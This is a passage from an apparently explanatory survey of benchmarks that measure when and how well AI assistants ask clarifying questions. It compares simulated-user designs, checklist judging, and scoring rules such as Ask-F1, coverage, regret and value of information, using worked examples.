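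These reasons are mostly about measurement, but the right rule also depends on how people behave. People probably answer two short questions in full but skip parts of a list of ten. If so, InfoQuest's simulated user reveals too little when asked two questions, and VagueBench's reveals too much when asked ten.

Scores from different benchmarks don't measure the same thing. An assistant that always opens with a five-part question would learn one hidden item from its first message in InfoQuest and all five in VagueBench. In the strict version of AskBench, an assistant given a request with five missing items could succeed only by opening with a question that covers all five.

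### Users who do not cooperate

InfoQuest's simulated user reveals as little as it can, but its instructions don't tell it to mislead. VagueBench's is even more helpful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper bound, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

RegretBench can vary how much the simulated user reveals. Ta and colleagues define three personas: a cooperative one that answers valid questions directly, a vague one that may hesitate or leave things out, and a contradictory one that sometimes gives conflicting information. The user wants the same thing in all three, so any difference in the results comes from how the user replies.

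The main results all use the cooperative persona, but Ta and colleagues also tested two models with the vague and contradictory personas. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.1 questions per conversation with the cooperative user, 2.0 with the vague one and 2.3 with the contradictory one. It identified what the user meant 71% of the time with the cooperative user and 67% with each of the others. Llama 4 Maverick asked 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5 questions respectively, but its success rate stayed at about 77%. Two models are too few to show whether these results are typical.

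*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses six personas for the simulated user. In its example, the user asks for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates, budget and preferred activities in one question. The table shows how each persona answers and what the assistant should do next.

| Persona | Reply to the four-part question | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
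| Precise | Kyoto, 12 to 14 March, about $800, temples | Answer |
| Partial-vague | Somewhere in Japan in early spring | Ask again |
| Off-focus | Asks whether Japan is safe to visit at the moment | Ask again |
| Contradictory | Wants it cheap, then says to ignore the budget and make it fancy | Ask again |
| Factually wrong | Wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower | Ask again |
| Refusal | Tells the assistant to just make the plan | Answer |

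The precise user answers all four parts at once, which InfoQuest's rules would forbid. Some of the correct next steps are debatable. The contradictory user could have changed their mind, in which case the assistant should follow the second statement and plan an expensive trip, though it would still have to ask where.

The simulated users in ClarifyMT-Bench don't respond to the assistant under test, because Luo and colleagues had language models write the conversations in advance. The 6,120 conversations are each two or three turns long, with six versions of each opening exchange. At each point, the tested model reads the conversation so far and either asks a question or answers, which tests whether it can tell when to stop asking. Like other tests that use recorded conversations, the benchmark can't show whether a better question would have got more out of a difficult user.

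Two of the tested models failed in opposite ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice 97% of the time with the contradictory user but only 15% with the user who refused to say more, because it kept asking. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was right 97% of the time with the precise user but only 37% with the vague one, because it tended to answer whatever the user said. Qwen2.5 7B would have looked better at judging when to stop if the test had used only cooperative users, and Gemini would have looked better if it had used only contradictory ones.

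## How yes/no checklists record progress

Most of these benchmarks record an assistant's progress with a series of yes/no decisions. In InfoQuest, each scenario has its own checklist of five questions.

### From five answers to a score

After every assistant message, the judge, Selene 1 Mini, answers the five questions one at a time. For each question, it receives a description of the user, the user's latest message and the assistant's reply, but not the earlier turns. The description includes the user's goal, obstacle and constraints, so the judge has all the information the assistant is supposed to find out. The judge writes a short explanation followed by "Yes" or "No". It is instructed to answer "Yes" only if the reply fully meets the criterion and is relevant to this user, and "No" if the reply is generic or incomplete.

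Each item counts once, the first time it gets a "yes". Let y(j, t) be 1 if the judge answers "yes" to item j at turn t, and 0 otherwise. The score for the conversation, which de Oliveira and colleagues call the return, is

return = max y(1, t) + max y(2, t) + … + max y(5, t),

where each maximum covers all the turns in the conversation. The conversation ends when the return reaches 5 or after ten turns, and the number of turns serves as a second score.

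Suppose an assistant first asks the lonely student how busy their week is, which satisfies the item about the academic schedule. Its second message asks about hobbies and satisfies no item. Its third suggests free events on campus, which satisfies the items about campus resources and the budget and brings the return to 3. If the assistant addresses cultural differences and the language barrier in its sixth message, the conversation ends there with a return of 5. If it never does, the conversation runs for ten turns and the return stays at 3.

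De Oliveira and colleagues chose yes/no questions because these gave the most consistent results in their early experiments. They also argue that such questions are easy to verify objectively and reduce the effect of a judge model's biases. This seems plausible, because rating a whole message from 1 to 10 requires deciding what separates a 6 from a 7, and the message's length or polish may influence the score. The answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the message contains a question about the student's timetable, is mostly a matter of fact.

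### Asking about a constraint and addressing it

The table shows the student's full checklist, with the swapped role names corrected, and what each item requires if the judge reads it literally.

| Did the assistant… | What earns a "yes" |
|---|---|
| identify potential campus resources for socializing? | A suggestion |
| inquire about the student's academic schedule to offer time management recommendations? | A question |
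| consider cultural differences in suggesting communication methods? | A suggestion |
| provide solutions that are budget-friendly for the student? | A suggestion |
| address language barrier concerns in their suggestions? | A suggestion |

Only one of the five items requires the assistant to ask anything. The checklist probably mixes asking with other behavior because the prompt used to generate the checklists calls for questions about both how well the assistant gathered critical information and whether it provided a good solution. The influencer's checklist is more balanced. In the summary that de Oliveira and colleagues print, two items are about asking (which platforms the influencer uses now, and what audience they want) and three are about considering, addressing or suggesting something.

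A good guess can satisfy a checklist item about suggestions. Suppose an assistant replies to the student's first message with "Try free events at a local university, such as a language exchange or an international students' club." The assistant doesn't know that the user is a student, has little money or struggles with the language, but the judge does, and could reasonably accept the reply for every item except the one about the schedule.

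The opposite problem is that a good question may earn no credit. "How much can you spend on going out?" is the right question for a student with a small budget, but it doesn't provide a budget-friendly solution, so a judge who reads the item literally will leave it open until the assistant suggests one. This fits poorly with the ideal of five turns and one targeted question per item. A lenient judge may accept the question anyway, but the result then depends on the judge's leniency, and yes/no questions were meant to reduce that dependence.

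There is a case for including items about suggestions, because the student wants useful advice, and an assistant that asks about the language barrier and then ignores the answer hasn't helped. But giving advice and asking questions are different skills, and a total score that combines them doesn't show which one an assistant is good at.

The item about the schedule also combines a question with a purpose, so an assistant can meet only part of it. It might ask about the timetable and never mention time management, or offer time management tips without asking. Model judges can be too generous in such cases. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes this in a checklist for how fully studies report their statistical models. One item required group sizes for all the models a study had tested. Language models often answered "true" after finding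 the sizes for only some of them, while human raters answered "false". The revised checklist splits the item in two, one for the final model and one for all the models tested. InfoQuest's schedule item could be split in the same way, into whether the assistant asked about the timetable and whether its advice took the timetable into account.

### Ten lists of tips

In the influencer's conversation, for example, GPT-4o-mini sends ten messages, each a list of at least seven tips, and never asks the user anything directly. The first three lists are about meeting people through support groups, hobbies or volunteering. When the user complains about the platforms they already use, the tips turn to posting and choosing platforms. When the user wishes for more time, the next list recommends sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. The last three lists are about authenticity, after the user worries about staying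 true to themselves.

Two of the tips include questions. The one in the fifth message follows advice to reflect on the user's audience: "Are they artists, activists, people with specific experiences?" The one in the sixth is similar but concerns the user's goals. Both read as things for the user to think about, and the user answers neither.

| Item on the influencer's checklist | What the conversation contains | Literal verdict |
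|---|---|---|
| Inquire about current platforms | No question about them | No |
| Ask about desired audience characteristics | A tip to reflect on the audience | Doubtful |
| Consider budget limitations | No tip about money | No |
| Address brand authenticity | Three lists of tips, all after the user raised the subject | Yes |
| Suggest specific new platforms | Discord, Tumblr and Medium, among others | Yes |

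On this reading, the return is 2 or 3. The assistant gets credit for authenticity because the simulated user volunteered the concern and the assistant responded to it. It gets credit for new platforms without learning anything about the user, since it could have recommended Discord to anybody. The user also volunteers that time is short, which is one of the five hidden constraints, but the influencer's checklist has no item about time, so the tips about short sessions earn nothing. The "yes" answers therefore don't reliably show which hidden items the assistant learned.

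One transcript can't show how often this happens. De Oliveira and colleagues chose it to illustrate what they describe as the most common failure, generic lists in place of questions. They don't print the judge's verdicts, but the conversation would have stopped early if all five items had been satisfied, so at least one was still open after the ninth message. GPT-4o-mini's average return over all the scenarios was 4.22. Either most of its conversations went much better than this one, or the judge marked items as satisfied more readily than a literal reading would allow. The transcript is consistent with both explanations.

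### Separating what the assistant asked from what it was told

A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by recording how each fact came up. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on travel planning with a simulated user who has hidden preferences, such as direct flights or a king-sized bed. The user reveals a preference when the assistant asks about the relevant subject. As in InfoQuest, the user also volunteers information when the assistant is stuck, in this case a random preference after several turns without progress. *UserBench* reports the preferences the assistant asked about separately from those the user volunteered.

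| Model | Preferences revealed by asking | Preferences volunteered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9% | 12.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2% | 17.7% | 28.9% |

The small Qwen model obtained the most information of the three overall but the least through its questions. GPT-4o obtained more than twice as much as Qwen by asking. About half of the information GPT-4o-mini obtained came from the user's hints.

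Test results can depend heavily on whether the simulated user volunteers information. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the user normally answers only what the assistant asks. In one variant of a summarising task, the user instead comments on a draft summary, for example to request a shorter one. Success rates were much higher with this user, often close to 100%.

*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gives credit only for answers that the agent draws out. Forty of its scenarios test whether an agent can establish what a design client needs. Each scenario has seven facts to find, and the client replies at most eight times. A fact counts when the client first states it in full in response to an appropriate question. Facts that the client volunteers don't count, nor do correct guesses in the agent's final summary. Under this rule, GPT-4o-mini would have received no credit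 for the influencer's remarks about time and authenticity.

Another option is to hide the replies from the judges, as *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses 49 business projects that engineers had delivered to real customers, with 266 unstated requirements in total. In one project, a warehouse wants each stack to contain a single product type where possible, but the request doesn't mention that different batches of the same product count as mixed. Five language models read the agent's questions without the customer's answers and decide whether answering any of them would reveal the requirement. The agent gets credit if at least three agree that it would, so it can earn credit by asking whether batches matter, but not by guessing that they do and separating them.

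This is a fairly clear measure of whether the agent asked, but it doesn't show whether the customer gave the information or whether the agent used it. FDE-Bench scores the finished work separately, so a lucky guess about the batches would still raise that score. If InfoQuest did the same, the assistant would get two scores in the lonely student example, one for its questions and one for its advice.

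### All or nothing in AskBench

AskBench also scores the final answer separately from the questions, but its checklist works differently from InfoQuest's. The judge reads the whole conversation, along with the original question and the correct answer, and lists the items that are still unresolved. When a request is missing details, an item is resolved only if the user has explicitly provided or confirmed it. For example, if an assistant correctly assumes that a patient with chest pain is elderly, his age is still unresolved.

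If the request contains a false claim, the assistant has to correct it explicitly before answering. In one example, a user believes that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by making the pancreas release insulin, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant points out that this describes a different group of drugs, and explains how metformin works only after the user confirms the mix-up.

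When Zhao and colleagues train their own models, the judge also marks which items each question targets. For the four missing details in the chest-pain case, a question about the patient's age and medical history would get the marks 1, 1, 0, 0. The model loses 0.8 points for a question that targets no item and 2 points for a premature answer. These marks are only for training. The benchmark reports coverage, which is measured among conversations that have a final answer and is the share in which every item was resolved before that answer.

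Coverage gives no credit for partial success. Suppose two assistants talk to the lonely student, and one resolves four of the five items while the other resolves one. Per-item scoring gives them 4/5 and 1/5, but both fail under coverage. Over several conversations, the two measures can rank assistants in opposite orders.

| | First conversation | Second conversation | Average items resolved | Coverage |
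|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Assistant B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3.5 | 50% |

Assistant A does better per item because it never misses many, while Assistant B has better coverage because it completed the task in one of its two attempts, although it did badly in the other.

It is therefore hard to tell from an average return how often an assistant finds everything. GPT-4o-mini's average in InfoQuest is 4.22, so the share of its conversations with a return of 5 (f) could be anywhere from 22% to about 84%. The other conversations have returns between 0 and 4. If they all had 4, the average would be 4 + f, so f would be 22%. If they all had 0, the average would be 5 × f, so f would be about 84%.

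Which measure is more useful depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues point out that in medicine and mathematics a single missing detail can change the correct answer, in which case four out of five isn't enough. But the lonely student would still benefit from advice that accounts for four of the five difficulties.

Even in AskBench, some items matter less than the all-or-nothing rule implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 57% of the requests with missing details but resolved every item in only 12% of them, so in roughly 45% of the conversations it gave the right answer with at least one item unresolved. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but in other cases the missing detail may not have mattered. Zhao and colleagues audited 50 of the AskBench checklists and found borderline cases in which the removed information wasn't strictly decisive.

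AskBench also reports a needless-question rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant asks at least one unnecessary question after all checklist items have been resolved. A conversation with one such question counts the same as a conversation with several. Unnecessary questions asked earlier don't count, so asking the patient with chest pain about his favourite food wouldn't raise the rate if a checklist item was still unresolved.

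The turn limit further narrows what the rate of needless questions measures. The assistant has only two chances to ask, so it can normally ask a needless question only if its first question resolved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of zero, but it seldom resolved everything early enough to ask one. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained to correct false claims resolved every item in 81% of the conversations about missing details and asked a needless question in 14%. It had far more opportunities to ask one than Gemini did, so a low rate is informative only when coverage is also high.

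### Unequal items and missing ones

The best argument for a checklist is that it shows where an assistant failed, while a single rating for the whole conversation shows only that something went wrong. Two assistants might both score 4 out of 5 with the student, but if one overlooked the budget and the other overlooked the language barrier, a developer would need to fix different things. Pan and Wang could trace Claude Opus 5.5's three failures in one group of scenarios to output specifications that it never settled. In some of these cases it repeated questions or asked about several things at once, and in others it stopped too early.

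However, a plain count treats all items as equally important, and they rarely are. A free event doesn't help the student much if they can't follow the language. Pan and Wang therefore mark four of the seven facts in each design scenario as critical. To succeed, the agent has to find at least 80% of the facts it didn't know at the start, including every critical one. This rule falls between giving credit for each item and requiring all of them.

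This rule can give different results for conversations in which the model found the same number of facts. GPT-5.6 Sol found six of the seven facts (85.7%) in each of two scenarios, but it passed one and failed the other because the fact it missed there was critical. Claude Opus 5.5 found an average of 98.2% of the facts across 39 scenarios but succeeded in only 34. Somebody still has to decide which facts are critical, and that may be hard for open-ended advice because the student might care most about money one week and about the language the next.

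A checklist can also include things that a good answer doesn't need. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that a small Qwen model's ratings agreed less with people's ratings when the model used a checklist. In one example, the task was to name the programming language of a short piece of code, and one checklist item was whether the answer recognised the printf function as characteristic of C. The answer "C" would be correct but fail that item. Similarly, an assistant could help the student find good company on campus without discussing cultural differences.

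A checklist can also leave out a useful question. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) builds checklists for AI-written clinical notes from users' feedback, and acknowledges that the items may miss anything the feedback didn't mention. Its checklists also give every item the same weight and don't allow "not applicable" as an answer. InfoQuest's checklists have the same limits. For instance, a question about the student's shyness isn't on the list, so it earns no credit but still uses one of the ten turns.

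FDE-Bench is harsher on such questions. Li and colleagues count every question that matches no covered requirement, even though a careful engineer might ask some of them.

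## How scores charge for needless questions

Suppose a user writes "Recommend a laptop" and the assistant asks fifty questions before it recommends one. It will probably learn the budget, the deadline and most of the other hidden items, so it would do well on a score that only counts recovered facts, although most users would have given up by the tenth question. A score that only checks the final answer, on the other hand, gives full marks to an assistant that asks nothing and happens to pick a suitable laptop.

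Trinh and colleagues classify agents by whether they ask when they need to and whether they succeed. An agent that succeeds without asking was lucky and may fail next time, while one that fails without asking returns a plausible but wrong result, which they consider the most dangerous case. They associate over-asking with agents that ask and still fail, but an agent could also succeed after asking fifty questions, which few users would like. A benchmark therefore needs a way to penalize questions that don't help.

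Three imaginary assistants make the methods easier to compare. Each gets the earlier laptop request, with its five hidden items: $900, Friday, video editing, low weight and a large screen. The silent assistant recommends a laptop straight away. The targeted assistant asks five questions, one about each item. The fifty-question assistant uncovers four items with four of its questions and nothing with the other 46.

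### Separate figures in VagueBench

Zhang and colleagues report several separate figures for VagueBench. One is the ask rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant's first message is a question rather than an answer. It should be high for vague requests and low for complete ones, and looking at only one of these rates can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to ask more, its ask rate rose from about 2% to 38% and 47% on the two kinds of vague request, but it also rose to 43% on the complete ones, so the model didn't become much more selective.

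VagueBench treats asking as the correct choice for every vague request. Two graduate students checked this on 100 vague requests and agreed in at least 96% of cases. But they saw each request next to the complete original, so they could notice a gap much more easily than an assistant can.

The ask rate ignores everything after the first message, so it can't separate five questions from fifty. Another figure does that:

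items recovered per turn = hidden items recovered / turns spent asking

With one question per turn, the targeted assistant scores 5/5 = 1 and the fifty-question assistant scores 4/50 = 0.08. (VagueBench would stop the fifty-question conversation after ten turns.) The silent assistant gets no score, because Zhang and colleagues include only conversations in which the assistant asked something. A model that rarely asks can therefore look efficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 0.80 items per turn on the vaguest requests and GPT-5.4 recovered 0.65, but Gemini's figure comes from just nine conversations, 3.6% of the 250 requests.

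Coverage F1 measures the final answer against everything the user wanted, whether the request stated it or not. Precision is the share of the answer's choices that match what the user wanted, so it falls when the assistant makes unsupported assumptions. Recall is the share of the user's wishes that the answer takes into account, so it falls when the assistant leaves something out. The two combine as

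coverage F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The laptop request states one of six items, the aim of getting a recommendation, and leaves out the other five. Suppose the assistant that asks no questions recommends a light office laptop with a small screen for $1,200. That answer reflects five choices (the aim, the weight, the purpose, the screen and the price), of which the aim and the weight are right. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/6 and coverage F1 is 36%. The correct guess about the weight counts as much as it would if the assistant had asked.

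The targeted assistant can reach a coverage F1 of 100%. The fifty-question assistant knows the aim and four of the five details, so if it assumes nothing about the fifth, its precision is 5/5, its recall is 5/6 and its coverage F1 is 91%. The 46 wasted questions don't lower this score. Readers therefore have to consider coverage F1 alongside the number of items recovered per turn, and decide how much each matters.

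### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench has a single score for the questions themselves. Trinh and colleagues define

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The fifty-question assistant is their own example. Its precision is 4/50 = 8%, its recall is 4/5 = 80%, and its Ask-F1 is

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

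Trinh and colleagues combine the two numbers with the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller one. An ordinary average of 8% and 80% would be 44%, and an agent that resolved every gap would never average below 50%, however many questions it asked.

If each relevant question resolves a different gap, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2 × gaps resolved / (questions asked + gaps in the task).

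The simplified formula gives the fifty-question assistant 8/55, which is again 14.5%, and the silent assistant 0/5, or zero. The original formula has no value for the silent assistant because precision would be 0/0. Under the simplified formula, an agent that resolves all five gaps with five questions scores 10/10. One extra question lowers the score to 10/11, or 91%, and five extra questions lower it to 10/15, or 67%. Each additional needless question lowers the score by less than the one before, and a 51st question would lower this agent's score by only about a third of a percentage point.

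Ask-F1 also implies a rule about when another question is worth asking. Suppose an agent has resolved four of the five gaps with four questions, for a score of 8/9, or 89%. A fifth question brings the score to 100% if it resolves the last gap and to 80% if it doesn't, so on average it raises the score only if its chance of success is above 4/9, or 44%. In HiL-Bench, however, a solution with even one unresolved gap is supposed to fail. An agent maximizing only Ask-F1 would therefore skip a question with a 30% chance of resolving the last gap, though an engineer would surely ask it.

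Trinh and colleagues use a different score for training because they found the harmonic mean awkward to train on, as it gives so little feedback along the way. The model gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap. At the end, the share of gaps found is added to its score. In the same situation, a fifth question that succeeds earns 0.3 points and raises the final share by 0.2, while one that fails loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score if the chance of success is above 1/6, or about 17%, so the agent with a 30% chance should ask.

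Trinh and colleagues report Ask-F1 for each domain rather than each task. Asking dozens of questions on a few tasks can therefore lower a model's precision for the entire domain, even if it asked sensibly on the others.

### Reward and regret in RegretBench

Ta and colleagues subtract the cost of the conversation from the value of its result:

reward = correct reading − token cost − penalties

The first term is 1 if the assistant chooses the interpretation the user intended, and 0 otherwise. The token cost is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the assistant produces, multiplied by a fixed weight. The simulated user's replies don't count toward it. Penalties apply when the software can't match a question to a supported one, when the assistant asks although the interpretation is already clear, and when it reaches the five-question limit without answering. They also apply when the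 user's reply is uncertain, contradictory or off topic, so an assistant can lose points even when its question is good.

The penalty is based on length, so two models that ask equally often can receive different penalties. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 both asked about 1.2 questions per conversation, but their token penalties were 0.18 and 0.11, respectively. A larger penalty for a long question is reasonable because it takes longer to read. But K2-V2 asked almost no questions and still had a token penalty of 0.18, so the penalty evidently covers more than questions.

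The same reward can be good on a hard request and poor on an easy one. Ta and colleagues therefore compare each model with a reference planner, a program that works directly with the benchmark's list of possible readings and supported questions. The planner has the same limit on questions and the same cost formula as the model. It doesn't have to write a question in words or interpret a reply, because it picks a supported question and receives the answer in a fixed format that updates its estimate of what the user means. The difference between the two is the model's regret:

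regret = planner's reward − model's reward

One request in RegretBench is "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", and several forts have that name. Suppose there are four, all equally likely, and asking for the country settles which one the user means. Suppose also that each question costs 0.05, and leave aside penalties and the cost of the answer. The planner asks for the country and gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An assistant that answers at once is right one time in four and gets 0.25 on average, so the most that asking can add is 0.70. Normalised regret expresses the loss as a share of that amount:

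normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward for answering at once)

| What the assistant does | Average reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the country and answers | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks two useless questions, then for the country, and answers | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Answers at once | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Asks one useless question, then guesses | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

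A value above 1 means that the assistant would have done better to guess without asking. If there were only two forts, answering at once would be worth 0.50 and asking could add only 0.45. The same two useless questions would then give a normalised regret of 0.10/0.45 = 0.22, because they waste a larger share of the possible benefit. When asking can add almost nothing, Ta and colleagues replace the denominator with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

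Regret is relative to the benchmark because the planner can only ask questions from its list. A person might think of a question that separates the forts faster, such as one about two features at once, but RegretBench might count it as unsupported. Ta and colleagues therefore present the planner only as a strong strategy within the benchmark's rules, not as the best possible conversation partner.

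The planner's task also looks much easier than the models'. A model's reward and its regret add up to the planner's reward, and in the main results this sum is between 0.995 and 0.998 for 15 of the 16 entries. The planner must therefore find the right reading almost every time, with almost no penalty. The lowest penalty among the tested models was about 0.10 per conversation, so an assistant that has to write in sentences probably can't get close to zero regret. Because the sum is close to 1, average regret is roughly 1 minus the reward and ranks the models in nearly the same order. Normalised regret adds more information because it accounts for how much there was to gain on each request.

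### The three assistants compared

Ta and colleagues don't give the values of their weights, so the last row of the table uses invented weights of 0.02 for each question and another 0.02 for each question that uncovers nothing. Each of the five hidden items is also assumed to have two equally likely values, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible laptops. The silent assistant therefore picks the right laptop about 3% of the time. The fifty-question assistant has narrowed the options down to two, so it picks the right one half the time.

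| Measure | Silent | Five targeted questions | Fifty questions, four useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden items found | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Ask rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Items recovered per turn | None | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Coverage F1 | 36% | 100% | 91% |
| Ask-F1 | 0% | 100% | 14.5% |
| HiL-Bench training reward | 0 | 2.5 | −2.6 |
| Reward as in RegretBench, with invented weights | 0.03 | 0.90 | −1.42 |

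The targeted assistant ranks first or ties for first on every measure. The measures differ in how they rank the silent assistant against the one that asks fifty questions. On coverage F1, the fifty-question assistant scores almost as well as the targeted one. On Ask-F1, it scores poorly but still beats the silent assistant, because an agent that resolves nothing scores zero and needless questions can't push a score below zero. Scores can fall below zero on the two measures that subtract a fixed amount per question, and on both of these the silent assistant beats the fifty-question one.

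Neither order is right for every task. Most people would rather ignore one bad laptop recommendation than answer fifty questions. But if the assistant were about to delete customer records from a database, fifty questions would be tiresome but much better than a wrong guess.

In practice, limits on conversation length prevent the most extreme cases. RegretBench would stop the fifty-question assistant after five questions, and InfoQuest would stop it after ten turns. Such a limit is a crude penalty, because it has no effect until the assistant reaches it and then blocks all further questions. AskBench does not penalize needless questions in its score, but reports their rate separately.

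### Scoring a question by what its answer improves

All of these measures depend on a list of things worth asking about. A benchmark can avoid needing such a list by having a model do a task twice, once without the reply to a question and once with it, and measuring how much the reply improves the result.

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, call this pragmatic evaluation. They started with trivia questions that require two or more facts and deleted one of the facts. For example, a question asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The text still identifies the composer as Terry Riley, but the sentence with his date of birth is gone. The tested model asks one question. A second model picks the best reply from about forty sentences, most of them irrelevant, and a third model tries to answer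 the trivia question with the chosen sentence added. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reply restores:

recovery = (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with the deleted fact − score without it)

On a set of 400 trivia questions, the third model scored 53.0 without the deleted fact and 71.7 with it. One of the researchers wrote a clarifying question for each, and the replies raised the score to 68.8, so the recovery was

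(68.8 − 53.0) / (71.7 − 53.0) = 84%.

GPT-4o's questions recovered 46%. Some sounded relevant but asked for information the model already had. In one example, the text said that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration, and the task was to find the years that president served. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, while the researcher asked when Nixon was president. A judge that checked only whether a question was on topic might accept both.

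The drawback is that the score also depends on the model that uses the reply. When GPT-4o took over the final step, the same questions from the researcher recovered only 62%. Toles and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised much of Wikipedia and so needed the deleted facts less. With the original model, even the best clarifying question could have improved the result on only 28.5% of the 400 trivia questions.

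Toles and colleagues also allow exactly one question and don't penalize it. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows one, two or three, and measures the effect on web research. Its 518 cases come from queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu. Each pairs a full query with a vaguer version that omits details such as the period, place or criteria. The tested model sees the vague version and asks its questions. A simulated user answers from the full query, or replies "unknown" if the query doesn't contain the answer. Another model then rewrites the vague query using only the questions and replies, and a search agent researches the rewritten query.

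This separation prevents the full query from leaking into the search. If the full query is about the best European universities for a master's degree in AI, and the tested model asks only about the region, the rewritten query can mention Europe but not the master's degree. Any improvement must come from something the model asked about.

To score the final answer, Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran the search agent once on each full query and extracted the important facts, with weights from 1 to 3. A new answer gets full credit for a fact it states completely, half credit if an important qualification is missing, and none otherwise. Suppose there are three facts with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the answer covers the heaviest fully, the next one partly and the lightest not at all. The score is

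100 × (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 67.

Without any clarification, the average score was 19.4. A needless question doesn't reduce the score directly, but it uses up one of the model's few questions. Models often wasted questions this way. When they could ask only one, the simulated user replied "unknown" 60% to 70% of the time, and questions about location alone failed even more often. Some of those questions may have been sensible but not covered by the full query.

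The best model also changed with the number of questions, as the average scores of two of the seven tested models show.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | ERNIE-4.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 28.3 |

Of the seven models, GPT-5.2 did best with one or two questions, and ERNIE did best with three. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that one question rewards a model for finding the most important gap, while three reward it for choosing well repeatedly. That is plausible, but ERNIE also played the simulated user, rewrote the queries and judged the answers. GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of ERNIE under other judges when each had one question, but the published check didn't cover three questions.

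### When a question is worth its cost

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) sets a question budget for a whole collection of requests rather than a fixed number per request, because some requests need three questions and others none. If the budget is 20%, the assistant may ask about one request in five and must choose the ones where asking will help most. The evaluators supply the clarifying questions and answers, so the score depends on when the assistant asks and not on how well it words the question.

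Not every ambiguous request needs a clarifying question. "She's from Boston" could refer to a town in Georgia, but it hardly ever does. Asking also doesn't help when the assistant lacks the knowledge to answer correctly even after clarification. The budget for questions should go to requests that the assistant would get wrong without clarification and right with it.

Zhang and Choi's method for finding requests that need clarification has a model write a clarifying question, generate ten possible user replies and group the replies that mean the same. The request probably has one obvious reading if all ten agree, and probably needs a question if they split evenly. With GPT-3 answering factual questions, asking about the 30% of requests that the method ranked highest brought 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size.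 With other models and tasks the advantage was often smaller, and in a few cases the method did worse than chance. The models tested, GPT-3 and members of the Llama 2 family, are now very old.

A question can have widely differing possible replies and still be of little use. In AskBench's chest-pain example, asking for the patient's age removes a lot of uncertainty about the patient, but the reply doesn't help if the ECG already settles the diagnosis. The value of information is how much the reply is expected to improve the result. An assistant should ask when that value outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering the question.

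Suppose an assistant assigns an 80% probability to one reading of a request and 20% to another. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question that settles the matter deducts c points. Answering at once scores 0.8 on average and asking first scores 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.2. If the two readings were equally likely, it should ask if c is below 0.5.

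The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier work on clarification usually ignored this possibility. Let a correction cost d, which includes the trouble of reading the wrong answer. Acting at once is then worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − d) = 1 − 0.2 × d.

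Asking is still worth 1 − c, so it is better only if c is less than 0.2 × d, meaning that the penalty for a correction must be more than five times the penalty for a question. This supports the case that Gan and colleagues make for answering the question about the Nile at once. The calculation favors asking the lonely student a question, because no single reading dominates and a correction would carry a larger penalty. If the wrong action can't be undone, d is very large and even a small doubt justifies a question.

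Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison before each message. A language model proposes several things the user might want and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's reply and estimates how good its answer would then be. It subtracts the penalties for asking and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. In a simulated household where the assistant had to respect a user's unstated cooking preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them when it had examples of other users to learn from. An assistant that asked at every opportunity satisfied about six percentage points fewer. Without those examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, using about an eleventh of the questions.

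One weakness of REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, is that it looks only one question ahead. In the earlier example, an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, learning the state of one doesn't help the assistant predict the alarm, so a question about either switch alone has no value. Asking about both would settle whether the alarm sounds, but an assistant that considers the questions one at a time would never ask the first.

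### Who sets the cost

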